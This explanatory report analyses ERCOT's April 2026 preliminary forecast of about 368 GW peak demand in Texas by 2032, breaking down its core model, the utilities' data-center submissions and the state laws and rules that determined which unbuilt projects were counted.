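# ERCOT's April 2026 forecast of 368 GW peak demand in Texas by 2032

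## The Texas grid, its peak demand and the April 2026 forecast

On 15 April 2026, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the nonprofit that runs the main Texas power grid, filed a preliminary forecast of electricity demand for 2026 to 2032 with its state regulator. It forecast a 2032 peak of 367,790 megawatts (MW), more than four times the record at the time. Planned data centers accounted for most of the increase. In a news release the same day, ERCOT (2026) quoted its chief executive, Pablo Vegas, as saying "we believe this forecast to be higher than expected future load growth." The release described the forecast as a snapshot for planning purposes and "not a prediction of what will be built".

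ERCOT thus published a figure that it did not expect to come true, but it had little choice about the data it used. Utility Dive reported that a 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, required the forecast to include the utilities' data on large customers.

### ERCOT, the regulator and the utilities

ERCOT's grid supplies about 90 percent of the state's electricity demand, according to Wamsted and Feaster (2026) in *Despite record summer demand, solar, storage kept ERCOT prices low*. It serves more than 27 million customers and has over 1,460 generating units, according to Butler (2026) in *ERCOT Operations*. ERCOT balances supply and demand from minute to minute, runs the wholesale market in which power plants sell their electricity, and studies which new lines the grid will need, but it does not own the plants or the lines.

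The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) regulates the state's utilities and oversees ERCOT, as FOX 7 Austin's *ERCOT sent back to drawing board after predicting quadrupled power demand* explains. The commission must approve ERCOT's rules. ERCOT's *PUCT Meeting* (2026) attributes this requirement to Senate Bill 2 of the 87th Texas Legislature (2021). The two bodies also work closely together. In April 2026, the PUCT's chair, Thomas Gleeson, opened a public commission meeting alongside ERCOT's board meeting.

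Utilities such as Oncor, CenterPoint and AEP own the wires and substations and connect customers to them. According to Vegas (2026) in *CEO Update*, before 2022 a large customer who wanted power dealt directly with the utility, and nobody coordinated these requests across the grid. ERCOT introduced an interim process in 2022 because growing demand had created a risk that nobody was fully evaluating the effects on the whole system. ERCOT's forecast still depends on what the utilities report. According to Texas Scorecard, Oncor alone reported about 109,554 MW of demand from new large customers by 2032, more than the entire grid has ever carried at once.

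Texas has to meet nearly all of this demand from plants on its own grid. Most of the continental United States belongs to one of two large networks, eastern and western, and a region that runs short can import power from others in its network. ERCOT's grid is separate from both and exchanges power only over a few direct-current ties. Those ties and the state's biomass plants together make up 1.0 percent of capacity in Butler's breakdown for summer 2026. FOX 7 Austin's *Can Texas' power grid handle the meteoric rise of AI data centers?* (2026) mentions a report that graded the state's grid planning D-minus, partly for this lack of connections. The isolation matters most in emergencies such as Winter Storm Uri, which disrupted power generation across the state in 2021 and forced ERCOT to impose rolling blackouts on millions of people.

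### Power, energy and the peak hour

A megawatt is a unit of power, the rate at which customers use electricity at a given moment. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a machine that draws one megawatt for an hour uses one megawatt-hour. Peak demand is the highest rate of electricity use in a period and can be far above the average.

ERCOT (2026) reported 51,550 gigawatt-hours of generation for July 2026, an average of about 69 GW over the month's 744 hours. Demand ranged from about 51 GW to about 91 GW. Power plants that could supply only the average of 69 GW would have left Texas about 22 GW short at the peak. Apart from what batteries can store, plants have to produce electricity at the moment customers use it. Planners therefore size plants and lines for the peak hour and accept that some of them stand idle for much of the year.

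Solar power has complicated this rule. The July peak came between 5 and 6 p.m., when solar plants still supplied 31.5 percent of demand, according to Wamsted and Feaster. The Texas Tribune reported that the generating capacity committed to the grid exceeded demand by more than 20,000 MW. The grid is under more strain later, when the sun has set and the batteries are running down. In its April newsletter, ERCOT (2026) summarised its outlook for May 2026, which identified 8 to 9 p.m. as an hour with some risk of an energy emergency, though below 1 percent. A customer who draws the same power around the clock adds as much to demand in that hour as to the afternoon peak.

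One gigawatt is roughly the output of a typical nuclear reactor, according to Rosenthal and Hast's *Texas Grid Predicts Record Demand as Heat Rises, Wind Power Sags* (2026). It can also supply about 250,000 homes at the peak hour, based on Butler's estimate of 250 residential customers per megawatt. Bloomberg Government's *ERCOT Forecasts Unprecedented Power Demand Growth* (2026) equates ERCOT's projected rise in demand with the output of almost 300 large reactors.

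### The record peaks

Peak demand in Texas has historically grown at a moderate pace. According to ERCOT (2025), the record rose from 57,606 MW in August 2000 to 65,776 MW in 2010, 74,820 MW in 2019 and 85,508 MW on 10 August 2023, an increase of about 28 GW over 23 years. The 2023 record still stood when ERCOT filed its forecast.

Demand broke the 2023 record on 21 July 2026, reaching 87,403 MW. The next day it rose to 91,308 MW, according to The Texas Tribune. Other sources give slightly lower values for the 22 July peak. ERCOT's July overview gives a preliminary 91,134 MW, and Wamsted and Feaster give 91,089 MW. *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026), from the federal statistics agency EIA, gives a rounded 91.1 GW. The figures differ by at most about a quarter of one percent, too little to affect any comparison with the forecast.

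Demand came close to breaking the peak record again in August. Rosenthal and Hast reported on 18 August that ERCOT expected demand to pass the record on each of the five days from 20 to 24 August. Mey (2026) found that average demand set a record of 74.5 GW in the week ending 22 August. But Wamsted and Feaster, writing in the fall with data through September, still gave 22 July as the date of the peak record.

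To reach 367,790 MW in 2032, the peak would have to rise by about 46 GW a year for six years. Each year's increase would exceed the total increase in Texas between 2000 and 2023.

### Long-term forecasts and seasonal outlooks

A long-term load forecast estimates electricity demand several years ahead. "Load" is the industry's word for demand, and also for a customer's site that draws power. Planners need these forecasts because transmission lines and power plants take years to build. According to ERCOT's newsletter, the forecasts' uses include transmission planning, resource adequacy (whether there will be enough generation) and outage forecasting.

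ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) describes the conventional part of its method. ERCOT divides its territory into weather zones and builds a separate model for each. The main driver of growth is the number of premises, which ERCOT projects from economic data for each county. This is a sensible way to forecast growth from many homes and businesses, because their number follows population and the economy fairly smoothly. It is little help in predicting whether one company will build a huge data center in a particular county in 2029. For such sites, ERCOT adds the figures that utilities report.

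A seasonal outlook forecasts peak demand for the coming summer or winter, only a few months ahead. Nearly every customer who will affect that peak is already connected, so the main unknowns are the weather and how quickly new sites increase their electricity use. ERCOT also publishes a monthly outlook, which estimates the chance of an emergency hour by hour.

Both kinds of forecast covered 2026, and they disagreed. The preliminary long-term forecast put that year's peak at 112,371 MW. In comments on its own filing, ERCOT put the coming summer's peak between 90,500 and 98,000 MW, Utility Dive reported. In June, Dan Woodfin, ERCOT's vice president for system operations, gave the board an estimate of around 92,200 MW, according to Axios' *Texas grid braces for record summer demand* (2026). The summer's actual peak was 91,308 MW, about 1 percent below Woodfin's estimate and some 21,000 MW below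 the long-term forecast. A cooler or hotter July would have changed the gap with Woodfin's estimate somewhat, but weather seems unlikely to explain the gap with the long-term forecast, even though 2026 was the year ERCOT had to guess least about.

### Large loads and data centers

ERCOT defines a large load as a customer site with a requested demand of 75 MW or more, and a medium load as one with at least 25 MW but less than 75 MW. At the peak hour, nearly 19,000 homes together use 75 MW. Large loads include cryptocurrency mines, factories, and oil and gas plants, but data centers dominate the category.

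A data center can need as much power as a city because its demand depends on how many computers it holds. A current AI chip draws about a kilowatt, often day and night. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and removing the heat takes more power, so a campus with several hundred thousand chips needs roughly a gigawatt. A data center may also run near its full draw for most of the year, while homes peak together on only a few hot afternoons, so it uses far more energy than a group of homes with the same peak.

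ERCOT received 198 new requests to connect large loads in the first quarter of 2026, which brought the total to about 410 GW (Billo, 2026, *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update*). Vegas told a Texas House committee in April that data centers made up 87 percent of that total.

That queue is easy to confuse with the forecast. Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026) describes the 367 GW as a "what if" figure for the case in which all the proposed sites come online. This is broadly right, but the figure can't include all of them, because the requests in the queue came to more than the entire forecast, which also had to cover every existing home and business in ERCOT's territory. The utilities' submissions for the forecast totaled less than the queue.

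### The week after the filing

ERCOT had already raised doubts in its 15 April filing, in which its general counsel, Chad Seely, told the PUCT that ERCOT "has concerns with using the preliminary load forecast values" in the Reliability Assessment, the commission's check on whether the grid meets its reliability standard, or in any other study of transmission and generation. Seely asked to consult the commission's staff about adjusting the values because, according to Texas Scorecard, many of the projects might be completed late, at a smaller size, or not at all.

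The commissioners discussed the forecast at their meeting in Austin on 17 April. The Texas Tribune reported that Gleeson wanted to "refine this number into something that's more usable". Commissioner Courtney Hjaltman explained that the PUCT could not dismiss the number because the long-term forecast is "the backbone of so much of what we do here" and every decision the commissioners make depends on its accuracy. Commissioner Kathleen Jackson wanted the state to accommodate the new loads, and even make things easier for them, while keeping the system reliable for existing customers (Webb, 2026, *Texas debates grid rule changes to connect data centers*).

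Two days before the commission's meeting, ERCOT itself called the forecast too high and asked for talks about changing it. The Tribune reported that both agencies agreed to develop a more accurate forecast before relying on one for long-term planning. FOX 7 Austin reported that the commission had sent ERCOT "back to drawing board" because it thought the projections inflated and speculative, which makes the meeting sound more like a rebuke than it was. ERCOT (2026) filed its request for an adjustment on 18 May. The PUCT scheduled the request for its 18 June meeting, and by the end of the summer ERCOT was auditing data centers' proposals to connect to the grid, as Mey reported.

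Vegas presented the forecast to ERCOT's board on 21 April. ERCOT's *Draft General Session Minutes of the Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) record that 2026 was described as a transitional year for forecasting methods, and that Vegas distinguished ERCOT's own load forecast from the utilities' large-load submissions. For each year, the chart on his slides showed peak demand with and without the new medium and large loads. The 2032 figures were 367,790 MW with them and 111,318 MW without. A note under the chart read "adjustments are expected".

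## How the 368 GW was added up

Vegas's chart gives two figures for 2032, 111,318 MW and 367,790 MW. ERCOT's analysts built most of the lower figure with a statistical model of how Texas uses electricity. The higher figure adds 256,472 MW of projects that customers have proposed to their utilities. ERCOT (2026) asked the utilities on 11 February to report these projects, with a deadline of 1 April. Two weeks after the deadline, it added them to its own forecast and filed the result in Project 58777, which Hobbs (2026), in *System Planning and Weatherization Update*, identifies as the PUCT's docket for the Reliability Assessment.

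The lower series is the core forecast, which ERCOT's chart labels "Forecast". The table lists it with the new large loads and the total, all in megawatts.

| Year | Core forecast | New large loads | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 98,087 | 11,443 | 2,841 | 112,371 |
| 2027 | 100,855 | 45,531 | 6,496 | 152,882 |
| 2028 | 102,420 | 108,416 | 10,543 | 221,379 |
| 2029 | 105,383 | 160,660 | 11,960 | 278,003 |
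| 2030 | 107,287 | 199,542 | 12,821 | 319,650 |
| 2031 | 108,023 | 225,466 | 13,226 | 346,715 |
| 2032 | 111,318 | 242,999 | 13,473 | 367,790 |

The slides Vegas presented contain every column except the remainder, which is the total minus the core forecast and the new large loads. The figures match Texas Scorecard's account of the filing, except that the core forecast for 2026 differs by one megawatt. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026), the notice of its May request, gives the same totals for 2029 and 2032.

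The core forecast grows by 13,231 MW in six years, or about 2.1 percent a year, while the total grows by 255,419 MW. The total's growth is very uneven, at 68,497 MW in 2028 but only 21,075 MW in 2032. Few developers who want power in 2032 had much reason to commit to a site by early 2026, so the utilities had fewer projects to report for the later years. The slowdown is therefore probably weak evidence of when the boom will end.

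### How ERCOT builds the core forecast

Lamb and Morris (2025), in *Long-term Load Forecast for 2025*, give the formula that ERCOT used a year earlier. With the term that ERCOT added in 2026 for large sites already operating, it becomes:

Core forecast = economic base + electric vehicles + existing cryptocurrency mines + large sites already operating − rooftop solar

The economic base is by far the largest term. It grows with the number of premises. In its 2025 method report, ERCOT counted homes, small businesses and industrial sites separately in each of the eight weather zones. It projects each count from Moody's forecasts of housing stock, population and non-farm employment, using an autoregressive model, in which each value depends partly on the one before it. In Lamb and Morris's slides, the resulting growth is only 1.1 to 1.3 percent a year from 2026 to 2031.

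A second set of models, all linear regressions, converts the number of premises into hourly demand. They estimate how much demand in a zone changes with the hour, the day of the week, the month, the number of premises and the temperature. ERCOT also tries the square and cube of the temperature, because demand does not rise in a straight line with heat. It tries temperatures from earlier hours too, because a building that has been hot since the morning needs more cooling. ERCOT fitted the models to a random 60 percent of the data from January 2019 to May 2024, chose the best ones using another 30 percent, and tested those on the last 10 percent.

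Because future weather is unknown, ERCOT ran its models 17 times for each forecast year, each time with the actual weather of one year from 2008 to 2024 and the same economic assumptions. For 2025, the peaks ranged from 78,594 MW with 2021 weather to 85,006 MW with 2011 weather, a spread of about 8 percent. ERCOT then averaged the highest summer hour from each of the 17 runs. Averaging by calendar date would have made the peak too low, because the hottest day falls on a different date each year and would have been averaged with cooler days from other years.

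ERCOT did this averaging separately for each zone, but the zones do not all peak in the same hour. To combine them, it arranged the averaged hours in the order in which high and low demand occurred in 2008. The zones' demand lined up more closely with the peak of the whole grid in 2008 than in any of the other 16 years, so this choice leans toward a higher total. ERCOT treats the result as its 50th-percentile forecast, meaning the actual peak should be higher about half the time.

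ERCOT forecasts electric vehicle charging with a separate model. It starts with Texas vehicle registrations by weight class, projects how fast drivers will switch to electric vehicles, and assigns those vehicles to substations, each with its own charging pattern. Maximum charging demand rises from 636 MW in 2026 to 2,641 MW in 2031. Lamb and Morris noted that this growth was slightly slower than ERCOT had expected, because sales had declined.

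Rooftop solar reduces the demand that the grid has to supply, so past grid demand understates how much electricity customers used. To avoid counting the panels twice, ERCOT adds their estimated past output back to historical demand before it fits the models, then subtracts their forecast output at the end. The 2025 method report puts the panels' maximum output in 2031 at 6,049 MW and their output at the summer peak at 2,410 MW, nearly enough to offset the maximum draw of the electric vehicles. But the same report forecasts that the summer peak will move from 5 p.m. to 10 p.m. starting in 2028. Panels produce nothing at 10 p.m., so ERCOT presumably calculated the 2,410 MW for an afternoon peak.

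ERCOT counted only part of the load from cryptocurrency mines because they switch off when power is expensive. About 3,700 MW of this flexible load was on the system in early 2025. From June to September, ERCOT counted 50 percent of it, or about 1,850 MW, during the afternoon hours of highest demand. It counted 15 percent, or about 555 MW, during the evening hours when net load (demand minus wind and solar output) is highest and supply is tightest.

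Throughout the model, ERCOT assumes that houses and appliances will remain roughly as efficient as they were in the historical data. If air conditioners improve faster than they did between 2018 and 2024, the economic base will be somewhat too high.

### What changed in the core forecast in 2026

The note on Vegas's chart shows the most important change, the inclusion of "known operational Large Load capacity".

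ERCOT's 2026 figure of about 98 GW includes growth at existing large sites beyond what they were drawing in April. According to Texas Scorecard, it assumes that every such site keeps to its ramp schedule, the timetable for increasing its power use after opening. ERCOT's filing also has a lower scenario of about 90.5 GW, in which the additions arrive more slowly, so some 7.6 GW of the core 2026 forecast depends on existing sites growing on time.

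That is a lot of growth for one year. By the count in its April newsletter, ERCOT had observed only 5.9 GW of large loads in operation, and another 3.2 GW had approval to draw power but were not operating. ERCOT's *2026 Summer Weather and Operations Outlook* (2026), prepared for the June board meeting, included only 466 MW of growth in cryptocurrency mining since September 2025 and about 1,725 MW of growth in large loads between May and September 2026. The periods do not match exactly, but the two additions together come to less than a third of 7.6 GW. At least for 2026, the core forecast already contained several gigawatts that ERCOT's operations staff did not expect by the end of the summer, so not all the speculative demand was in the amounts added to it.

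*July 2026 Update to WMS* (Hanson, Lackey and Warnken, 2026) summarizes further changes that ERCOT described to a working group in the summer. ERCOT used 2022 as its base weather year, whereas the 2025 forecast had used the pattern of 2008. It expected less from rooftop solar, because installations were growing more slowly and the panels were likely to produce less than it had assumed. It also replaced the fixed summer schedule for cryptocurrency mines with a response that varies with grid conditions, based on how the mines had behaved.

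ERCOT's base forecast also now has two versions, with and without the cuts in demand that large customers make to reduce their transmission charges. These charges are based on each customer's demand when the grid peaks in each month from June to September, a system known as four coincident peaks, or 4CP. A factory that correctly guesses when a peak will occur and shuts down for an hour can lower its charges for the whole next year. ERCOT observed about 4,300 MW of such cuts in 2025, when the summer peak was 83,679 MW. The version of the forecast without the cuts is 3.1 to 3.3 GW higher in each year from 2026 to 2031.

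These summer changes may not all apply to the figures filed in April. Hanson and colleagues report that ERCOT set the 2026 peak to match the median in its monthly outlook. ERCOT's summer forecast in June was 92,211 MW, almost 6 GW below the core forecast in the April filing, so the working group probably saw a lower, revised version.

### The utilities' submissions by type

The new large loads dwarf all these refinements. Vegas's slides divide them as follows, again in megawatts.

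| Year | Data centers | Cryptocurrency | Industry | Oil and gas | All new large loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 7,401 | 2,475 | 650 | 917 | 11,443 |
| 2027 | 39,719 | 3,518 | 1,080 | 1,214 | 45,531 |
| 2028 | 99,350 | 5,611 | 1,805 | 1,650 | 108,416 |
| 2029 | 149,258 | 7,126 | 2,259 | 2,017 | 160,660 |
| 2030 | 186,958 | 7,676 | 2,721 | 2,187 | 199,542 |
| 2031 | 211,624 | 8,576 | 2,919 | 2,347 | 225,466 |
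| 2032 | 228,420 | 9,076 | 2,996 | 2,507 | 242,999 |

Cryptocurrency mines are physically data centers too, but ERCOT lists them separately. The industry category includes plants that make hydrogen and synthetic fuels from electricity, and the oil and gas category includes refining and chemicals.

Data centers make up 65 percent of the new large loads in 2026 and 94 percent in 2032. In 2028 alone they add almost 60 GW, about two thirds of the highest demand the Texas grid has ever served. The other three categories together reach 14,579 MW in 2032, more than the core forecast grows in the whole period. Oncor, the utility that serves the Dallas area, accounts for 45 percent of the 2032 total. Texas Scorecard reports that its share of the submissions starts at only 5,018 MW in 2026.

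Most of this demand was new to the forecast. In 2025, ERCOT added up the utilities' figures in much the same way and got a 2031 peak of 218 GW, according to Lamb and Morris. The 2031 figure in the 2026 forecast was 129 GW higher, at about 347 GW. The two forecasts hardly differ for 2026, at 109 and 112 GW. The rules for counting a project changed between them, so the comparison is not exact, but nearly all of the increase is in later years, for which few of the sites exist yet.

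### The remaining 13,473 MW

For 2032, the core forecast and the new large loads add up to 354,317 MW, 13,473 MW short of the published total. The slides have no separate line for the difference. It is almost certainly medium loads, because the note on Vegas's chart includes them in the total, while the breakdown by type covers only large loads.

The filing supports this reading for 2026. Texas Scorecard reports that ERCOT put new medium and large loads for that year at about 15 GW combined. The large loads of 11.4 GW plus the remainder of 2.8 GW come to 14.3 GW, close to that rounded figure. The size of the remainder in 2032 is also plausible, since it would correspond to between 180 and 540 medium sites of 25 to 75 MW each.

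In its February request, ERCOT required utilities to provide a notarized statement for large loads but not for medium ones. The 13.5 GW of medium loads is therefore the least documented part of the forecast. It is slightly larger than the six-year growth of the core forecast, which ERCOT has documented best.

### Whether ERCOT reduced the requests

ERCOT could have scaled the submissions down before adding them, as it did in one of its two 2025 forecasts. That forecast applied delays and cuts based on how earlier projects had turned out, and it put the 2031 peak at about 145 GW. The other used the utilities' figures as received and put the peak at 218 GW.

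The April 2026 figure appears to contain no such reduction. The note on Vegas's chart describes the utilities' projects as "added to the base forecast". According to Texas Scorecard, the new state rule lets ERCOT ask the PUCT for an adjustment if it has evidence such as "actual historical realization rates", and ERCOT did not make that request until May. If ERCOT had cut the large loads by even 10 percent, the medium loads would have to come to almost 38 GW in 2032 to reach the published total, nearly three times the amount left over without a cut. This is strong evidence but not proof, because ERCOT's slides do not give the medium loads separately.

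A separate reason to reduce the figures is load diversity, which means that customers do not all peak at the same time. If one plant peaks at 100 MW at noon and another at 100 MW at midnight, the grid never has to supply them with 200 MW at once. ERCOT accounts for this in its core forecast by modeling demand hour by hour and aligning the zones on a common calendar, but for the new large loads it seems to have added each site's full megawatts to the peak.

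This probably makes little difference for data centers. Hanson and colleagues expect the new large loads to have a high load factor, meaning that their average demand will be close to their maximum. When sites use nearly constant power all day, their combined peak is only slightly below the sum of their individual peaks.

ERCOT seems to have treated cryptocurrency mines inconsistently. It counted existing mines at half their capacity in the afternoon peak of its 2025 forecast, but it appears to have counted all 9,076 MW of new mines in the 2032 total. Counting the new mines at 50 percent would lower that total by 4,538 MW, and counting them at the 15 percent ERCOT used for the evening hours when supply is tightest would lower it by 7,715 MW. Even the larger correction is only about 2 percent of the total, too little to explain why ERCOT itself considered the forecast too high. The total depends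 much more on how many data centers open and how much of their requested power they use.

### Two percentages to correct

RTO Insider's *ERCOT Prelim Forecast* (2026) described 367 GW as "a staggering 430% increase" over the 2023 record of 85,508 MW. The forecast is 430 percent of that record, so the increase is 330 percent, or 282,282 MW. ERCOT's April newsletter makes a smaller error by calling 85,508 MW the 2026 system peak, although the grid set that record in August 2023. The 2032 forecast is about 4.0 times the July 2026 record, an increase of roughly 300 percent.

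Data centers account for 228,420 MW of the 367,790 MW peak forecast for 2032, or 62 percent. None of these data centers contributed to the 2023 record, so all of their demand counts as growth, and they make up 81 percent of the increase over that record. The core forecast supplies 9 percent of the increase, and the other new large loads and the apparent medium loads supply about 5 percent each. Bloomberg's *Texas Grid Issues Dramatic Power Demand Growth Projection* (2026) attributed "more than 60%" of the projected increase to data centers, which is literally true but far too low. That figure matches their share of the entire 2032 peak, which includes demand from existing homes and businesses.

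The 81 percent figure probably understates data centers' share, because it leaves out any in the medium category and those already operating, whose growth ERCOT counts in the core forecast. Adding cryptocurrency mines would bring the share to 84 percent.

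## Which unbuilt projects Texas rules put into the forecast

The 2032 total includes 228 GW of data centers because utilities reported them. ERCOT did not choose the projects, and a new state rule in 2026 required it to get the PUCT's approval before counting them at less than their reported size. ERCOT therefore published the sum of the utilities' figures and then asked for a lower total. Two laws led to this arrangement, and the first had little to do with data centers.

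### The 2023 law on load without a contract

Before the 2023 law, ERCOT left a large new customer out of its planning until the customer provided financial security, a deposit or guarantee that protects the utility if the project fails. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2023), customers usually provided it "relatively close" to the date they wanted power. A new transmission line can take years to build, so ERCOT often counted the customer too late for the line to be ready when the customer needed it. ERCOT also limited the load forecasts that utilities could submit. The problem was worst in areas with heavy oil and gas development, and existing sites that switched to electric equipment added more demand at short notice.

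The Legislature responded with House Bill 5066, which took effect on 13 June 2023, according to LegiScan's *TX HB5066* (2023). Its main provision concerns the certificate a utility needs before it can build a transmission line. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 5066* (2023) requires the PUCT to consider "additional load currently seeking interconnection" when it decides whether the grid needs the line. This includes load from customers who have not yet signed an interconnection agreement, the contract under which a utility connects a site. The utility that would serve them determines how much load to count.

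The law also required ERCOT to identify regions whose lines could not carry their existing and forecast load, and to write a plan for each. Again, the load was whatever the local utility "reasonably determined" it to be. The only region the law named was the Permian Basin, the oil field in West Texas. Data centers became the main users of the looser standard, while oil and gas projects make up only about 1 percent of the new large loads forecast for 2032.

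House Bill 5066 does not mention ERCOT's long-term forecast. But if the PUCT has to count load without signed interconnection agreements when it reviews a proposed transmission line, ERCOT has good reason to count the same load when it plans one. RTO Insider's *ERCOT, PUC Refining Future Load Projections* reports that the commission also declined to exempt ERCOT from including certain loads without such agreements, and that Gleeson asked ERCOT to refine its method.

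### Officer letters

When a project had no signed contract, ERCOT accepted a letter from an officer of the utility to an officer of ERCOT as evidence that the project was real. ERCOT's *Capacity Demand and Reserves Report December 2024* (2024) defines this officer letter as an attestation of "confidence" that a load will connect even though nobody has signed the agreement. ERCOT's 2025 method report defines a contract as an agreement signed by all parties, with a financial commitment already in place. ERCOT's unadjusted 2025 forecast counted projects with letters the same way as projects with contracts, using the sizes and dates the utilities had given.

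A developer who walks away from a contract can lose money, but an officer letter commits the developer to nothing. The utility executive who signs the letter may know a lot about the land and the nearest substation, but probably knows much less about the developer's financing or the other sites it is considering. Utilities also have a financial stake, because they earn a regulated return on the lines they build.

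Even if every letter is honest, together they could greatly overstate demand. Suppose five developers are competing for the same tenant, a technology company that wants one data center. Each has land, engineers and a plausible schedule, so an executive could reasonably vouch for any of the five projects. If ERCOT counts them all, its forecast includes four data centers that won't be built.

### What Senate Bill 6 requires of developers

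By 2025, legislators were also worried about lines built for customers who never arrive. Senate Bill 6 took effect on 20 June 2025, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025). The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) requires the PUCT to write standards for connecting customers above a threshold of 75 MW, or a lower one if the commission finds it necessary. The standards must support business development while minimizing "stranded infrastructure costs".

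The law does not forbid duplicate requests, but under these standards a customer must disclose whether it is pursuing a substantially similar request elsewhere in Texas whose approval would lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. The utility may share this information only with the PUCT and ERCOT, so Oncor can't compare its list with CenterPoint's, and only the PUCT and ERCOT can match the duplicates. Customers may anonymize sensitive details, which could make the matching harder. The rule also covers only requests within Texas, so a developer choosing between a site in Texas and one in Ohio doesn't have to disclose the Ohio request.

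The standards must also set a fee of at least $100,000 for the first screening study. For a 500 MW data center, the minimum works out to $200 per megawatt, too little to discourage a developer planning to spend billions of dollars. Financial security is a more serious obstacle. It can be a set amount per megawatt, a contribution to construction costs, or security under an agreement to pay for major equipment in advance. The customer gets the security back if it meets its schedule for increasing its power use and then stays in operation. If the customer withdraws, the law requires a refund "in whole or in part", after deductions for what the customer owes.

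Under the PUCT's draft rules, a developer who withdrew would get back only 20 percent of the security left after the utility had covered its costs, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. To get all of the remaining security back, a developer would have to operate at the contracted peak demand for five years. BTW Media reported that customers would also start paying transmission charges once capacity became available, possibly before their sites were operating. This would make it expensive to reserve much more power than a site needs.

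A customer must also show that it controls its site. Mondaq's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* describes a draft under which a deed, a lease or a purchase option would be enough. An option lets a developer reserve land without committing to buy it, so this requirement is fairly easy to meet. Senate Bill 6 does not require evidence that a data center has a tenant or has ordered its chips.

These duties could not screen projects out of the April forecast because they apply to customers only through the PUCT's standards, which were unfinished. *Now What?*, by Warner, Dyer and Klug, gave July 2026 as the expected completion date. BTW Media later reported a target of December. Individual utilities could already demand deposits and documents, but Texas had no uniform requirement when the utilities compiled their lists.

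### The forecasting rule, 16 TAC 25.370

Senate Bill 6 orders the PUCT to set the criteria ERCOT uses to include forecast large load in its models and reports on transmission and generation. This affects the forecast less directly than Utility Dive's account suggests. The provision applies "notwithstanding" the unsigned load that the 2023 law requires the PUCT to consider, so the commission could set a stricter test for ERCOT's forecast than the one it must apply to line certificates.

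The same provision covers large load "of any peak demand", so the forecasting criteria can apply to sites below 75 MW. A 60 MW site can enter the forecast without having to meet the disclosure and security standards, which start at 75 MW unless the PUCT lowers the threshold.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas proposed its forecasting rule on 18 September 2025, according to Warner and colleagues. The rule became section 25.370 of Title 16 of the Texas Administrative Code. In slides from that October, the commission said the rule aimed to improve accuracy and exclude "phantom" load (Public Utility Commission of Texas, 2025). Under the proposal, a project would count if it had a signed interconnection agreement. A project with an officer letter would still count, but only if the letter was backed by financial commitments, evidence of site control and disclosure of duplicate requests.

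The final rule also lets ERCOT request an adjustment to the total. ERCOT can support the request with past realization rates, meaning the share of requested power that customers actually drew by the date they gave, or with "other objective, credible, independent information", as Texas Scorecard quotes the rule. According to ERCOT, the public then has 14 days to comment before the commission decides.

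In 2025, ERCOT made its own reductions to the total. In April 2026 it could express doubts about the total but needed the PUCT's approval to lower it, so it published a figure it did not believe. The approval requirement is reasonable because it makes ERCOT defend its reductions in public instead of choosing them alone. Its weakness is that the unadjusted number comes out first and gets the headlines.

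### The Compliance Plan

ERCOT collected the utilities' data for the April forecast using the criteria in its 2026 Regional Transmission Plan Compliance Plan. The Regional Transmission Plan is ERCOT's regular study of which transmission lines the grid will need.

ERCOT required notarized statements for large loads. This may have made executives more careful about signing, but a notary only confirms who signed, and the requirement gave developers no additional reason to build. Sierra Club still lists contracts and officer letters as parts of the forecast, and says ERCOT distrusts the 2026 total because both are uncertain.

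The criteria excluded some projects in the connection queue. The new large loads in the 2032 forecast come to about three fifths of the queue at the end of March. This is only a rough measure of how strict the criteria were, because some of the missing projects may have been planning to reach full size after 2032.

ERCOT had limited confidence in the criteria. In its May notice, it argued that the industry had examined them less closely than the criteria for Batch Zero, its one-time joint study of large loads.

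### A 500 MW data center under successive rules

Suppose a developer takes an option on ranch land in January 2025 and asks the local utility for power. The developer plans to use 100 MW in 2028, 300 MW in 2029 and 500 MW from 2030. It has no tenant and will not provide security until 2027. The table shows when this project would enter ERCOT's count under each set of rules.

| Rules | Step at which ERCOT counts the project | When |
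|---|---|---|
| Practice before House Bill 5066 | The developer provides financial security | 2027 |
| Officer letters, as used in 2025 | A utility executive vouches for the project | Early 2025 |
| Compliance Plan | The utility reports the project with a notarized statement | By 1 April 2026 |

Under the Compliance Plan, the utility must first find that the project meets the criteria and report it to ERCOT. ERCOT then adds 100 MW to the total for 2028, 300 MW for 2029, and 500 MW for each later year. The core forecast includes none of this demand because the site is not yet operating. ERCOT does not adjust these amounts based on how likely it thinks the developer is to succeed.

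Suppose the developer also makes a request to a utility in another part of Texas, and intends to build at whichever site gets power first. If both utilities report the project and nobody matches the requests, the forecast for 2030 includes 1,000 MW for a data center that will use at most 500 MW. Disclosure under Senate Bill 6 would let ERCOT find the duplicate, but ERCOT would still need a rule for deciding which site to count, or whether to count half of the demand at each.

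If the developer drops the project in May 2026, the published forecast still includes the full amount. Correcting it requires a PUCT-approved adjustment or a new forecast.

### How much of the growth came from the rules

ERCOT's unadjusted forecasts rose steeply between 2023 and 2026, partly because ERCOT counted more kinds of projects and partly because developers requested more power. The rule change probably mattered most at the beginning. Under the practice that House Bill 5066 was meant to end, ERCOT did not count projects without financial security, so the 2023 forecast has no total comparable to the later ones. By March 2024 utilities were submitting officer letters, and ERCOT's December 2024 report lists the projects in those letters as a separate category of load.

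The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) gives the estimate that accompanied Senate Bill 6, 130 to 150 GW of "additional load growth" by 2030. Added to the existing peak of 86 GW, that would make 216 to 236 GW. But ERCOT's unadjusted 2025 forecast reached only 218 GW, and not until 2031, so the estimate was more likely for total peak demand, probably from the 2024 forecast. If so, the forecast for 2030 more than doubled in two years, to about 320 GW in the April 2026 filing.

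The two causes are easier to separate for the change from 2025 to 2026. The unadjusted forecast for 2031 rose by 129 GW, and medium loads appear to account for about 13 GW of the 2026 figure. Even if ERCOT had counted no medium loads in 2025, including them would explain only about a tenth of the increase.

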